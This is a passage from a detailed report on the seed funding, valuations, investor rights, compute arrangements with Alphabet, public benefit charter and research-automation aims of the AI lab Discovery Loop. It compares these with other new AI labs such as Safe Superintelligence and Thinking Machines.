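The founders of humans& want to train AI to help groups of people work together, for example by asking questions, remembering what each person needs and coordinating among them. They see this as an alternative to systems that do tasks on their own. Peng came from Anthropic, and Zelikman and He came from xAI. Goodman is a professor at Stanford, and Harik was one of Google's first ten employees.

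Harik and the venture firm SV Angel reportedly led the $480 million round. Nvidia, Bezos and Google's venture arm GV also invested. The total includes whatever Harik invested himself, so outside investors contributed less than the reported figure, as they did with Project Prometheus.

### Safe Superintelligence

The first of these billion-dollar rounds came in September 2024, though it was not called a seed round. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had started Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a researcher from OpenAI. Less than three months later, they raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel and an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. The company had about ten employees, so it raised about $100 million per employee, more than three times Discovery Loop's figure.

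The company announced the amount without naming a stage. Maginative calls the round a seed, but others use different labels, so it belongs in the separate list of large first rounds with River AI and Project Prometheus. As a seed, it would rank just below AMI Labs, and Discovery Loop's position would not change.

Safe Superintelligence's founders planned to build only a safe superintelligent system and to sell nothing until it existed. Co-founder Daniel Gross said at the time that they wanted investors who would support a couple of years of research and development before anything came to market. By late 2025 the company had released no product and had published very little about its methods.

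The company's reported valuation rose anyway, from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, when the company raised another $2 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia were among the later investors. Meta then tried to buy the company, according to press reports, and Sutskever declined. Gross left for Meta at the end of June 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

### A higher price and a return in cash

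On paper, the first investors in Safe Superintelligence multiplied their money within seven months. The exact multiple depends on the type of valuation, since an early investor's gain is the rise in the price of a share. If no other shares were issued in between, that rise equals the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money valuation. Press reports did not say which kind either figure was. The possible results run from 5, if $5 billion was pre-money and $32 billion post-money, to 6.4, if it was the other way round:

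$30 billion ÷ $6 billion = 5

$32 billion ÷ $5 billion = 6.4

The same calculation corrects a common description of the Thinking Machines talks. PYMNTS speaks of a fourfold increase, from $10 billion to $40 billion, both pre-money. But the seed investors' own $2 billion accounts for part of that increase. Their gain would be smaller:

$40 billion ÷ $12 billion ≈ 3.3

Even a multiple of 3.3 is probably too high, because the $40 billion would cover every share, including those that Nvidia bought in March 2026 and any that employees have received since the seed round. If these newer shares made up 5% of the company, the older shares would be worth $38 billion and the multiple would fall to about 3.2.

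For seed investors, both multiples are only paper gains. The new price is what someone was willing to pay for a small number of new shares, and that money goes to the company. Early investors receive cash only if another company buys the business, if it lists on a stock exchange and they sell, or if they find a private buyer for their shares. Meta's approach to Safe Superintelligence might have led to such a payment, but Sutskever refused, so the investors kept their shares whether or not they wanted to sell. The Next Web reports that Murati has the deciding board vote on major corporate decisions at Thinking Machines, so investors there may also have to wait for the founder to agree.

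A later round can even leave early investors worse off if the company does badly. Suppose Thinking Machines raised $5 billion, later failed to meet expectations, and sold itself for $5 billion. If all investors had a standard liquidation preference and ranked equally, and leaving aside Nvidia's shares from March, the new investors would have a claim to $5 billion and the seed investors to $2 billion. The proceeds would be split in proportion to those claims, so the seed investors would get back about $1.4 billion of their $2 billion, even though their shares had once been worth more than three times what they paid. If the new investors had the right to be paid first, the seed investors would get nothing. The actual rights of investors in Thinking Machines are private, as they are at Discovery Loop.

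### What a backer of Discovery Loop can learn from these cases

Of the five other labs, Safe Superintelligence raised its first large round 27 months ago and Thinking Machines almost 17 months ago, while AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and humans& all raised theirs less than eleven months ago. A venture fund usually has about ten years to return its investors' money, so these rounds are too recent to give a success rate. The rising valuations also shouldn't be counted as five separate successes, because many of the investors backed more than one of the labs and all the labs raised money during the same long AI boom.

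The two older cases are more useful as a guide to the first year or two. Safe Superintelligence raised twice its original sum after seven months, and Thinking Machines was seeking two and a half times its seed round after four. Experiments on the scale Dean describes use up money quickly, and if Discovery Loop follows the same course, its backers should expect a much larger round in 2027, which would dilute their stakes.

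Both labs also lost founders. Five of the nine they had between them left for Meta or OpenAI within about a year of the first large round. This should worry anyone who invested in Discovery Loop mainly because of its four founders' careers. However, those founders have worked together far longer than Murati's team had, and they left senior positions at Google to start the company. Their long partnership probably lowers the risk of a dispute like the one in January 2026, but it does less to protect against a rival's offer to a single founder or to the other 39 staff.

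The record is of little help on technical matters. None of these five labs set out mainly to automate research, and the companies closest to Discovery Loop in that aim, Recursive Superintelligence and Periodic Labs, raised money on a different scale. Thinking Machines does show that a lab whose models are not yet among the best can earn revenue from tools it needed for its own work. Discovery Loop has also built such tools, but Dean has not said that he plans to sell them.

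## What investors paid for Discovery Loop's shares

Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation. The only available figures, $10 billion and $50 billion, come from press reports about talks in August and September. Neither the company nor any investor has confirmed that the round closed at either valuation.

### The two reported valuations

According to Stanciuc, the August report, from Business Insider, put the sum under discussion at about $1 billion. That was probably the seed round, since the sum is close and the lead investors committed that month. But Stanciuc does not say whether the $10 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money, and the company raised about $200 million more than reported. Investors may have bought extra shares at the original price or agreed to a higher one. If they had planned to buy 10% for $1 billion and instead paid $1.2 billion for the same 10%, the post-money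 valuation would be $12 billion.

By 12 September, 38 days after the launch, the reported price was five times higher. 界面's *AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news site, relayed a report that the company wanted to raise a new round at about $50 billion. It added that the terms could change and that the company might not close the round at that price. The brief doesn't give the amount sought or name a lead investor, and it is again unclear whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money.

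The $50 billion is therefore an asking price, apparently for a different round. 界面 contrasts it with the $1 billion the company had sought a month earlier, and Wilson Sonsini had called the seed round the company's "initial funding round". Thinking Machines Lab also asked for about $50 billion in late 2025, but those talks failed.

FutureSearch (2026), a service that publishes machine-written forecasts, provides weak additional evidence of the seed price. Its forecast mentions databases that put the valuation in the seed round at around $10 billion, but they may have copied that figure from the August report. The forecast also treats Thinking Machines' $5 billion round as closed, although the headline it cites describes the lab as still "closing in" on the money.

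A public filing could show the price. A Delaware company that issues preferred shares normally files a certificate of incorporation with the state, and anyone can order a copy. The certificate usually lists the original price of each preferred share, the liquidation preference and the number of shares the company may issue. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives a ceiling for the post-money valuation. The actual valuation may be lower because companies often authorise more shares than they issue.

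### How much of the company $1.2 billion bought

Each reading of the press reports implies a different stake sold:

$1.2 billion ÷ $10 billion post-money = 12%

$1.2 billion ÷ ($10 billion pre-money + $1.2 billion) ≈ 10.7%

$1.2 billion ÷ $50 billion post-money = 2.4%

If the August figure of about $10 billion is right, the backers own between a tenth and an eighth of the company, whether that valuation is pre-money or post-money. At $50 billion, their stake would be about four-fifths smaller. The timing suggests that the leads, at least, invested at a valuation near $10 billion. Some individuals may have come in later at a higher price. But even if the first $1 billion went in at $10 billion pre-money and the last $200 million at $50 billion pre-money, the investors would together own about 9.5%.

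Ineffable Intelligence's $5.1 billion valuation is post-money, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-DeepMind Star David Silver Raises Record $1.1B Seed*, so investors bought about 22% of the company for $1.1 billion. The table gives the same calculation for the other labs, including Recursive Superintelligence, which is working on AI systems that improve their successors. Recursive came out of secrecy in May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation (AI Industry Daily, 2026).

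| Lab | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.53 billion | 22.7% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $5.1 billion | 21.6% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | 16.7% |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | $4.0 billion, if $4.65 billion is post-money | $4.65 billion | 14.0% |
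| humans& | $480 million | $4.0 billion, if $4.48 billion is post-money | $4.48 billion | 10.7% |
| Discovery Loop, if $10 billion is pre-money | $1.2 billion | $10 billion | $11.2 billion | 10.7% |

Three of the labs come out at exactly $4.0 billion before the new money if the valuations reported for Recursive and humans& are post-money. Press coverage of those two labs doesn't make that certain, but founders and investors tend to negotiate in round numbers, so the match is a good reason to read the figures that way. The match also suggests that investors in the first half of 2026 priced a lab with well-known researchers and no product at about $4 billion, whether it raised $480 million or $1.1 billion.

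At $10 billion pre-money, Discovery Loop would have cost two and a half times that rate, the same price as Thinking Machines a year earlier. A 2.4% stake would be far outside the range in the table. Even Safe Superintelligence sold about 6% in its second large round, when, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports, it raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation.

### Why the price says more than the size

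The price investors pay for a given fraction of a company is a better measure of their demand than the size of the round, which depends partly on what the company plans to spend. A lab that needs thousands of specialised chips asks for a billion dollars, while a software company with equally eager investors may want only $5 million.

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round would have bought investors 23% of the company at a $4 billion pre-money valuation, but only 2.4%, roughly a tenth as much, at $50 billion post-money. The headline would have been the same in both cases, although investors at the higher valuation would have had to be far more optimistic about the company.

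Comparing actual rounds by size can mislead in the same way. Discovery Loop raised only 9% more than Ineffable Intelligence, but if the August price held, investors valued Discovery Loop at two and a half times as much before the new money. At that price, Thinking Machines' valuation before the new money would have been no higher than Discovery Loop's, even though Thinking Machines raised $800 million more.

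The size of the stake sold doesn't indicate the share price either. Discovery Loop and humans& would both have sold 10.7%, but each percentage point cost about $112 million at Discovery Loop and about $45 million at humans&.

A $10 billion valuation is stronger evidence of a company's worth when investors put in $1.2 billion than when they put in $10 million, because several firms have then risked large sums on it. A single enthusiastic investor can set a very high valuation with a small cheque. The 200 or more individuals in Discovery Loop's round add little evidence about its price, since smaller investors mostly accept the lead investor's terms.

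The September report also complicates Dean's statement that the round was oversubscribed. Suppose the seed round was still open at $10 billion pre-money while the company was asking $50 billion pre-money for the next one. Anyone allowed into the seed round could hope for a quick gain on paper:

$50 billion ÷ $11.2 billion ≈ 4.5 times the price paid

Many investors would want such a deal even with no opinion about research automation. Dean has not said when the excess offers arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether any came from such investors.

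### What a backer has to believe

A valuation of $10 billion for a company with no announced product sounds extravagant, but the number alone does not show how optimistic its buyers were. One way to find out is to work backwards from the return they want. The example below treats all the investors as a single backer who paid $1.2 billion at $10 billion pre-money. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, and none comes from the company or its investors:

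- Later rounds dilute the backer's stake by half.
- The company has a 10% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the shares become worthless.
- The backer wants to get back three times the investment on average, counting both outcomes.

The stake starts at 10.7% and falls to about 5.36%. Three times $1.2 billion is $3.6 billion. Because the backer receives anything in only one case out of ten, that one case has to pay ten times as much, or $36 billion. The company must then be worth:

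$36 billion ÷ 5.36% ≈ $672 billion

Very few companies have ever been worth that much. If we also assume that the stock market would price Discovery Loop at 25 times its annual profit, the company would have to earn about $27 billion a year to be worth that much.

The same calculation can be written as a formula:

value needed = post-money valuation × target multiple ÷ (chance of success × share of the stake kept)

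$11.2 billion × 3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = $672 billion

The outcome a backer needs does not depend on how much they invested, except that the investment adds slightly to the post-money valuation. A scientist who put in $100,000 needs the same $672 billion outcome as a venture firm that put in $400 million, provided they paid the same price and want the same return. Doubling the price doubles the required outcome, so the missing valuation matters more than the $1.2 billion raised.

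The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The next table keeps the price and the dilution fixed and varies the other two.

| Chance of success | To break even on average | To double the money | To triple it | To get five times the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $448 billion | $896 billion | $1,344 billion | $2,240 billion |
| 10% | $224 billion | $448 billion | $672 billion | $1,120 billion |
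| 20% | $112 billion | $224 billion | $336 billion | $560 billion |
| 30% | $75 billion | $149 billion | $224 billion | $373 billion |

A backer who gives the company a 10% chance of success, rather than 30%, needs it to be worth three times as much if it succeeds to expect the same return. An investor who thinks a successful Discovery Loop would be worth $1 trillion needs only a 6.7% chance of success to triple the money on average, while one who expects $100 billion needs a 67% chance. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors think research automation is likely to work or think it is unlikely to work but would pay off enormously if it did.

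A different price changes every figure in the table. Under the original assumptions, a company valued at $50 billion post-money would have to become worth $3 trillion. At Ineffable Intelligence's price it would have to become worth $306 billion, and at AMI Labs' price, $272 billion. If investors did value Discovery Loop at about $10 billion, they were more confident of its success than the other labs' backers were of theirs, expected it to be worth more if it succeeded, or accepted a lower return.

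The target of three times the money is less greedy than it sounds. Over a venture fund's usual ten years, it works out at about 11.6% a year. The dilution of one half may be too mild for a company that buys so much compute. Three later rounds that each sold 20% would be enough to cause it:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A fund can rely on average returns if it makes many separate bets, but even ten bets with a 10% chance each would all fail about 35% of the time. Few funds can afford ten bets of this size. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* notes that the lead investors' funds now depend on a single company much more than is normal at the seed stage. Bets on different AI labs are not separate either, since a fall in demand for AI shares would hurt all the labs at once. A cautious investor would want a higher average return to make up for these risks.

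### Do special rights inflate the headline valuation?

A headline valuation counts every share, including the founders', at the price new investors paid. Critics object that preferred shares carry extra rights, so their price is a poor guide to the value of the founders' ordinary shares. According to FutureSearch, databases list the security in Discovery Loop's seed round as convertible preferred stock, the usual kind, but the company has not confirmed this.

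The most important right here is the liquidation preference. Investors with a standard preference can give it up by converting their preferred shares into ordinary ones. They convert when their percentage of the sale price is worth more than their money back. The table applies this choice to Discovery Loop, again assuming $10 billion pre-money and ignoring later rounds and debts.

| Sale price | Investors' 10.7% without a preference | Investors with a standard preference | Left for founders and staff |
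|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $107 million | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $321 million | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $6 billion | $643 million | $1.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| $11.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 billion |
| $30 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $26.8 billion |

At any sale price below $11.2 billion, the preference pays investors more than their percentage would. They would recover all their money even if the company lost 89% of its headline value. With this partial protection, investors can agree to a high price without believing the company is worth that much today.

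Suppose, for illustration, that the insurance and other rights account for a fifth of what investors paid per share. An ordinary share would then be worth 80% of a preferred one, and the founders' side of the company would be worth $8 billion instead of $10 billion. Adding the investors' $1.2 billion gives $9.2 billion, so the headline valuation of $11.2 billion would be about 22% too high. Nobody can estimate the real fraction without seeing the terms.

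Harsher terms would widen the gap. With a double preference, investors would receive $2.4 billion before anyone else was paid. With a "participating" preference, they would take back their $1.2 billion and also receive 10.7% of the remainder, for a total of about $1.39 billion in a $3 billion sale. Founders can sometimes get a more impressive valuation by conceding rights like these.

Shares set aside for staff also inflate the figure. Investors often count them in the pre-money valuation even if the company hasn't handed them out yet. If Discovery Loop had reserved 15% of its shares after the round for employees, about $1.7 billion of the $10 billion would be for shares that nobody had received yet.

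The objection is sound as far as it concerns the founders' wealth, but it has less force against using price as a measure of appetite. The outcome that has to justify a $10 billion price is a very large success, and in that case a standard preference is worth nothing, since investors do better by converting. To see how little it contributes, change one assumption in the earlier example. Keep the 10% chance of success, but add a 40% chance that somebody buys the company for just enough to repay every investor, leaving a 50% chance of nothing. The repayment is worth $480 million on average:

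40% × $1.2 billion = $480 million

Success now has to supply the other $3.12 billion of the $3.6 billion target, so the company would need to reach a value of about $582 billion instead of $672 billion. Even with a generous chance of getting their money back, the backers must believe in an outcome of similar size. The preference helps far more if they only want to break even, because it then cuts the required value from $224 billion to about $134 billion.

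Valuations can also still be compared between labs if their investors received similar rights, because the same bias then raises every valuation. If both companies sold shares on standard terms, those terms could not explain why investors valued Discovery Loop at two and a half times as much as Ineffable Intelligence. Unusual terms might explain part of the difference, but neither company has published its terms.

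In practice, the preference may pay investors less than the amounts in the table. A lab that fails has probably spent its cash on compute, so a buyer would mainly be paying for the people and the software. Later investors would also have claims, possibly ahead of the seed investors'. A rival could also hire the people without buying the company, as OpenAI and Meta did at Thinking Machines, and the preference gives investors no claim on what the rival pays those hires.

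## Alphabet's two roles, the company's charter and the other terms

Alphabet owns shares in Discovery Loop and also supplies the company's computing capacity, so it can gain both as a shareholder and as a seller.

The two companies have said little about the supply agreement. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm, calls it a "long-term partnership", and GeekWire reports that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, which runs to August 2027. In his and Hassabis's launch-day memo, Pichai said the companies will also work together on a research framework for machine-learning systems, but he did not say who will own the results.

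Nor is it public whether Discovery Loop pays for the compute. In the same memo, Pichai called Google a "Cloud partner", which leaves the question open. At least three arrangements would fit the public statements:

- Discovery Loop pays the full price out of the cash it raised.
- It pays a reduced price, so the same cash lasts longer.
- Alphabet paid for some of its shares with computing credits instead of cash, and the $1.2 billion includes them.

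The third would change what the $1.2 billion figure means. If Alphabet had contributed $200 million in credits, for example, Discovery Loop would have $1 billion in cash and could spend the rest only at Google.

### Following $100 million around the circle

Suppose Alphabet buys $100 million of Discovery Loop's shares for cash, Discovery Loop spends the same amount on Google's cloud over the next year, and the service costs Google $60 million to provide. Both figures are invented because neither company has published the real ones.

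| Step | Alphabet | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet buys shares | Pays $100 million | Receives $100 million and issues shares |
| Discovery Loop rents chips | Receives $100 million and records it as revenue | Pays $100 million |
| Google runs the chips | Spends $60 million | Runs a year of experiments |
| Position after a year | Holds the shares, having spent $60 million overall | Has its results, but none of Alphabet's cash |

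Alphabet has bought $100 million of shares at a net cost of $60 million, and has reported $100 million of revenue that came from its own money.

Critics call such deals circular. They worry that investors will mistake this revenue for independent demand, because a supplier that finances many of its customers can increase its sales quickly even though much of the money came from the supplier itself. They also worry about the share price. A supplier that expects to get part of its money back can afford to pay more than a venture firm, and a high price from one buyer makes the company look more valuable to everyone else. The deals also concentrate risk, because a supplier loses both a customer and an investment if a lab fails. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, and they lost both loans and sales when those customers failed.

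Defenders reply that Alphabet takes a real risk because it bought shares, which nobody has to repay. If Discovery Loop fails, Alphabet will have provided a year of expensive computing for very little. The lab, meanwhile, gets chips that are hard to find. The 40% saving in the example also depends on Google having spare capacity. If another customer would have paid $100 million for the same chips, Alphabet has given up that sale, and the shares have cost it the full $100 million.

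For this particular deal, the defenders have the better case on revenue. According to the headlines collected on DoNews' *Alphabet* page, Google's cloud business took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82% more than a year earlier. Even if Discovery Loop spent its whole round at Google within a single quarter, it would account for less than 5% of that:

$1.2 billion ÷ $24.8 billion ≈ 4.8%

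In the same quarter, Alphabet reported $99 billion of investment gains, four times its cloud revenue. A stake that multiplied in value would therefore matter far more to Alphabet than Discovery Loop's cloud bill. The worry about the share price is also weaker here, because Radical and Khosla led the round and neither is a cloud company, though Radical owns part of Crusoe, which builds data centres. The circularity argument is stronger for all such deals across the industry taken together than for this one.

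### Google's contract with Thinking Machines Lab

Google has a better-documented agreement with Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its seed round and expanded its use of Google's cloud in April 2026. TechCrunch's sources valued the contract in the "single-digit billions", according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026). The lab rents machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which trained and ran its models twice as fast as older hardware in early tests. It also uses Spanner, a database that Dean and Ghemawat worked on at Google.

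eWeek names Nvidia as an investor in the lab but mentions no stake for Google. Money can still travel in a circle, only with an extra stop. Nvidia buys shares in Thinking Machines, Thinking Machines pays Google, and Google buys chips from Nvidia. Such a loop is harder to detect than Alphabet's with Discovery Loop, since no single company is both the investor and the direct supplier.

If Google really has no stake, a new lab can get a large amount of Google's computing capacity without selling it any shares, and Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop needs another explanation. Alphabet may have wanted a financial interest in the work of four people whom Pichai had failed to keep, or early access to their research on infrastructure. Neither company has given a reason.

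### What the money buys

Little of the roughly $28 million that Discovery Loop raised per employee is likely to go on pay. If each of the 43 people costs the company $1 million a year, a generous assumption for a staff that includes people early in their careers, the annual payroll is $43 million, or less than 4% of the round. Compute can cost much more. Running 10,000 AI chips around the clock for a year uses:

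10,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 87.6 million chip-hours

Each extra dollar in the hourly price therefore adds $87.6 million to the annual bill. Discovery Loop's price is not public, and rental prices vary widely with the type of chip and the length of the contract. The prices below are illustrations, not market quotes.

| Price per chip-hour | 10,000 chips for a year | Chips and payroll | How long $1.2 billion would last |
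|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $175 million | $218 million | 5.5 years |
| $4 | $350 million | $393 million | 3.1 years |
| $8 | $701 million | $744 million | 1.6 years |

A discount from Alphabet that halved the price from $4 to $2 would give the company almost two and a half more years before it had to raise money again.

The number of chips matters just as much. With 50,000 chips at $4 an hour, the $1.2 billion would last about eight months. Dean has compared the scale of his experiments with that of much larger organisations, but he has not said how many chips those experiments use. The money could therefore pay for several years of research or less than one year of very large training runs.

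### What the charter requires

Discovery Loop is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form the state introduced in 2013. Such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

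Cheaper solar energy is one of Discovery Loop's long-term targets, Stanciuc reports. Suppose the company's systems found a better material for solar cells. One manufacturer offers $500 million for exclusive rights, while licensing the material to everyone would bring in $300 million. The directors of an ordinary company could choose the smaller sum, but they would have to defend it as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation could openly justify it on the grounds that more people would get cheap power. They could also take the $500 million, since the law requires them to weigh the three interests but doesn't set how much each should count.

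Dean says the company aims to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster. When he announced the round, he gave no example of a decision he would make against the company's financial interest. The company also hopes to sell faster discovery, so this stated aim would seldom conflict with profit. The harder questions are who gets the discoveries and at what price. The certificate of incorporation would show whether the founders committed themselves to anything narrower.

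Few people can enforce the duty. Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance the three interests, and in a private company they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. If investors paid the reported $10 billion pre-money, 2% cost them:

2% × $11.2 billion = $224 million

Two hundred individuals investing $100,000 each would together own less than 0.2%. The scientists on the list therefore could not sue unless a large venture firm or one of the founders joined them, and a patient who needed a medicine the company had developed could not sue at all.

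If a shareholder did sue, the court would apply a test that is lenient toward the directors. The law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. *Terra Incognita* (2020), a law article, proposes adapting a stricter test, "entire fairness", in which a court examines both how directors reached a decision and whether the price was fair. Such a test could matter if directors with ties to Alphabet ever approved a cloud contract with it, but Discovery Loop has not said who sits on its board.

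The legal form does not limit the company's profits or require it to publish its research, test its systems for safety or charge low prices. The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they can keep the report private unless the company's own rules require them to publish it. Shareholders can vote to turn the company into an ordinary corporation, normally by a simple majority of the shares.

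Weiss (2026), writing in the Arizona State Law Journal, is sceptical of the claimed advantages of alternative company forms. Profit caps, one of the stronger devices, often fail when shareholders have strategic goals or can benefit indirectly. Discovery Loop has announced no cap, but Alphabet is this kind of shareholder. It could profit from the cloud contract and the joint research even if its shares returned nothing.

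### How independent the backers are

The individual investors have little power over the company, so their names matter mainly as a recommendation. Dylan Reid, a venture investor, said of Dean's own investments in other startups that a name like his is "a sign that somebody in really advanced technology has looked at this". Goldman (2025), in *Jeff Dean, Google’s chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave*, counted 37 AI startups that Dean had backed in two years, or about one every 20 days. At that rate, even a very able investor cannot study each company for long, and the same may be true of some of the people who have now backed Dean's company.

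Most of the prominent backers also have ties to Alphabet, to Radical or to the founders.

| Backer | Tie to Alphabet | Tie to Radical, the founders or another investor |
|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy | Chairs the board | None known |
| John Doerr | Director since 1999 | Chairs Kleiner Perkins |
| Vint Cerf | Employee until the summer of 2026 | None known |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Former employee | Reportedly an investor in Radical and its adviser; friend of Dean |
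| Fei-Fei Li | Former employee | Scientific partner at Radical; Radical and Dean have both backed her company |
| Raquel Urtasun | None known | Founded a company that Radical has backed |

Hennessy and Doerr are still Alphabet directors. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both, and shareholders re-elected them that June. Doerr is connected to Alphabet, Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital, three of the six firms and companies in the round. He is also a trustee of a trust that holds more than 22 million Alphabet shares. Cerf's tie has ended. CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google, Looks Ahead to AI* (2026) reported that he planned to retire in early July, about a month before Discovery Loop's launch.

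The evidence of ties to Radical is strongest for Li. Jacobs, in *Radical Reads*, calls her the firm's scientific partner and lists World Labs, which she founded, among its investments. Dean had also put his own money into World Labs, so he and Li have now backed each other. The source for Hinton's role at Radical is weaker. It is a profile page called *Radical Ventures* that gets the name of one of the firm's founders wrong. There is better evidence for his friendship with Dean, as the notes to Radical's podcast, listed on PodRocket's *Radical Talks*, describe the two as "longtime collaborators and friends". The *Radical Ventures* page also lists Waabi, Urtasun's self-driving company, among the firm's investments.

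None of this is improper, and people who have worked with the founders know things about them that a stranger cannot. But ties reduce the number of separate judgements on the list. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to back a good company as a bad one. Three experts who decide independently then shift the odds that the company is good by a factor of eight:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If Hinton, Li and Urtasun simply followed the same venture firm, Radical, they count as one decision and shift the odds only by a factor of two. Each may have decided independently, but all three have a reason to listen to Radical, and outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced them. Dean also chose which seven of more than 200 individuals to name, and nobody has published a list of those who declined.

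Alphabet's rules require its audit committee to review deals in which a director has a personal interest. Among other things, the committee considers whether an unrelated party could have got similar terms. A deal is exempt if the director's only interest is a holding of less than 5% in the other company. At the reported price, 5% of Discovery Loop would have cost about $560 million, nearly half the round. Hennessy and Doerr probably own much less than that, so the committee may not have had to review the investment or the cloud contract because of them.

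## What research automation is and how well it works

Discovery Loop's investors have backed an attempt "to automate the experimental loop", as Dean put it in the launch posts that Jacobs and Dean reprinted. Most experimental science follows this loop, with each result shaping the next experiment.

### One turn of the loop

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI systems choose experiments, includes a sample task that shows what one turn involves. An AI system has to pick 500 million tokens of training text for a small language model from a pool ten times that size. The pool holds raw web pages in nine languages, with spam and cookie notices mixed among news and encyclopedia articles. Chinese has 1.47 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, but all nine languages count equally towards the score. The score is the model's average loss, which measures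 how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

1. The AI system proposes a baseline, a simple version for later attempts to beat. Each language gets about 55.5 million tokens with no filtering. That is more than four times the Zulu text available, so the Zulu pages repeat.
2. A second AI agent writes the code that builds this selection, then trains the small model on it.
3. A scoring program measures the trained model's loss in each language.
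4. The first system reads the nine results and tries to work out what caused the worst ones.
5. It proposes another experiment, such as deleting menus and cookie notices, and the cycle starts again.

A better score can be due to chance. Suppose the baseline scores 4.00 and the cleaned text scores 3.96 (invented figures, where lower is better). If the system retrains the baseline on the same pages in a different order and gets 3.95, the improvement may be luck. If several reorderings all score between 3.99 and 4.01, cleaning the text probably helped. Skipping this check saves compute, but later experiments may then build on a gain that does not exist.

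In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar loop called autoresearch. Critics said he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years to choose training data and model designs. Fortune (2026) explained that AutoML systems tend to pick changes at random or by imitating evolution, whereas an AI agent can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, the AutoML method for designing a model's structure, was far less powerful than his loop. Quoc Le, one of Discovery Loop's founders, helped invent that method at Google, so the company's plan continues work he began about ten years ago.

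### Why machine learning comes first

Every step in the sample task runs on a computer, and a program can score the result without waiting for a person. Scoring a TasteVal entry typically takes less than ten minutes. A second reason for starting here, Dean said, is that the team will be "our own first customers". If an automated experiment produces a better training method, the company can use it the same day and find out whether it works.

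Speed matters because each round can use the lessons of the one before. An experiment that takes two hours allows thousands of rounds in a year:

8,760 hours ÷ 2 hours = 4,380 rounds

A laboratory test that takes two weeks allows 26 rounds of testing a year. Robots can run more tests in each round, but they cannot make cells grow faster. Jaffe and Sherburn draw the same distinction for computing, where a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster of chips only allows more experiments per round.

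OpenAI reports that 35 of 322 proteins whose shapes its GPT-6.2 model designed, or about 11%, attached to their targets in the laboratory (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). Somebody had to make all 322 to find out which ones worked. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine. Trials in patients can take years, and more computing can't shorten the wait to see whether people recover.

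AI agents have begun to handle physical experiments too. *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy* (Linford, 2026) relays a case from Wired in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates, calculated where in the brain to put it and injected an epileptic mouse. The agent then stopped because of an equipment error. This was the right response, since an injured animal cannot be restored from a saved copy the way a crashed training run can.

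Dean makes a modest claim for these later fields. He wrote at launch that the approach can help with "important subproblems" in nearly all of the fourteen engineering goals that the US National Academy of Engineering calls its Grand Challenges. A subproblem might be predicting which of a thousand materials will conduct electricity best. A computer can narrow that list quickly, but a laboratory still has to make the most promising materials.

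### Assistance, automation and self-improvement

Three different activities go by similar names, and they differ in who chooses the next experiment and in where a good result ends up.

| Activity | Who chooses the next experiment | Where a good result goes |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | A scientist, with help from an AI tool | To the scientist |
| Research automation | The AI system, over many rounds | Into the system's next experiment |
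| Recursive self-improvement | The AI system | Into the AI system itself, which then does better research |

Research automation has no clear boundaries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, divides the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A company that automated twenty of those tasks and left the rest to people could truthfully say that it automates research.

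Discovery Loop has described its work in terms of all three activities. In its launch posts, the company promises automation. In December, Dean wrote of systems that "enable researchers and engineers to solve more complex problems", which is assistance. In the same post he said that the company's infrastructure lets it "automatically improve our systems based on the resulting observations" and that agents are working on its models. This is self-improvement in the sense that AI is helping to build better AI. He did not say that each gain makes the next one larger or quicker to find, as the stronger idea of recursive self-improvement requires.

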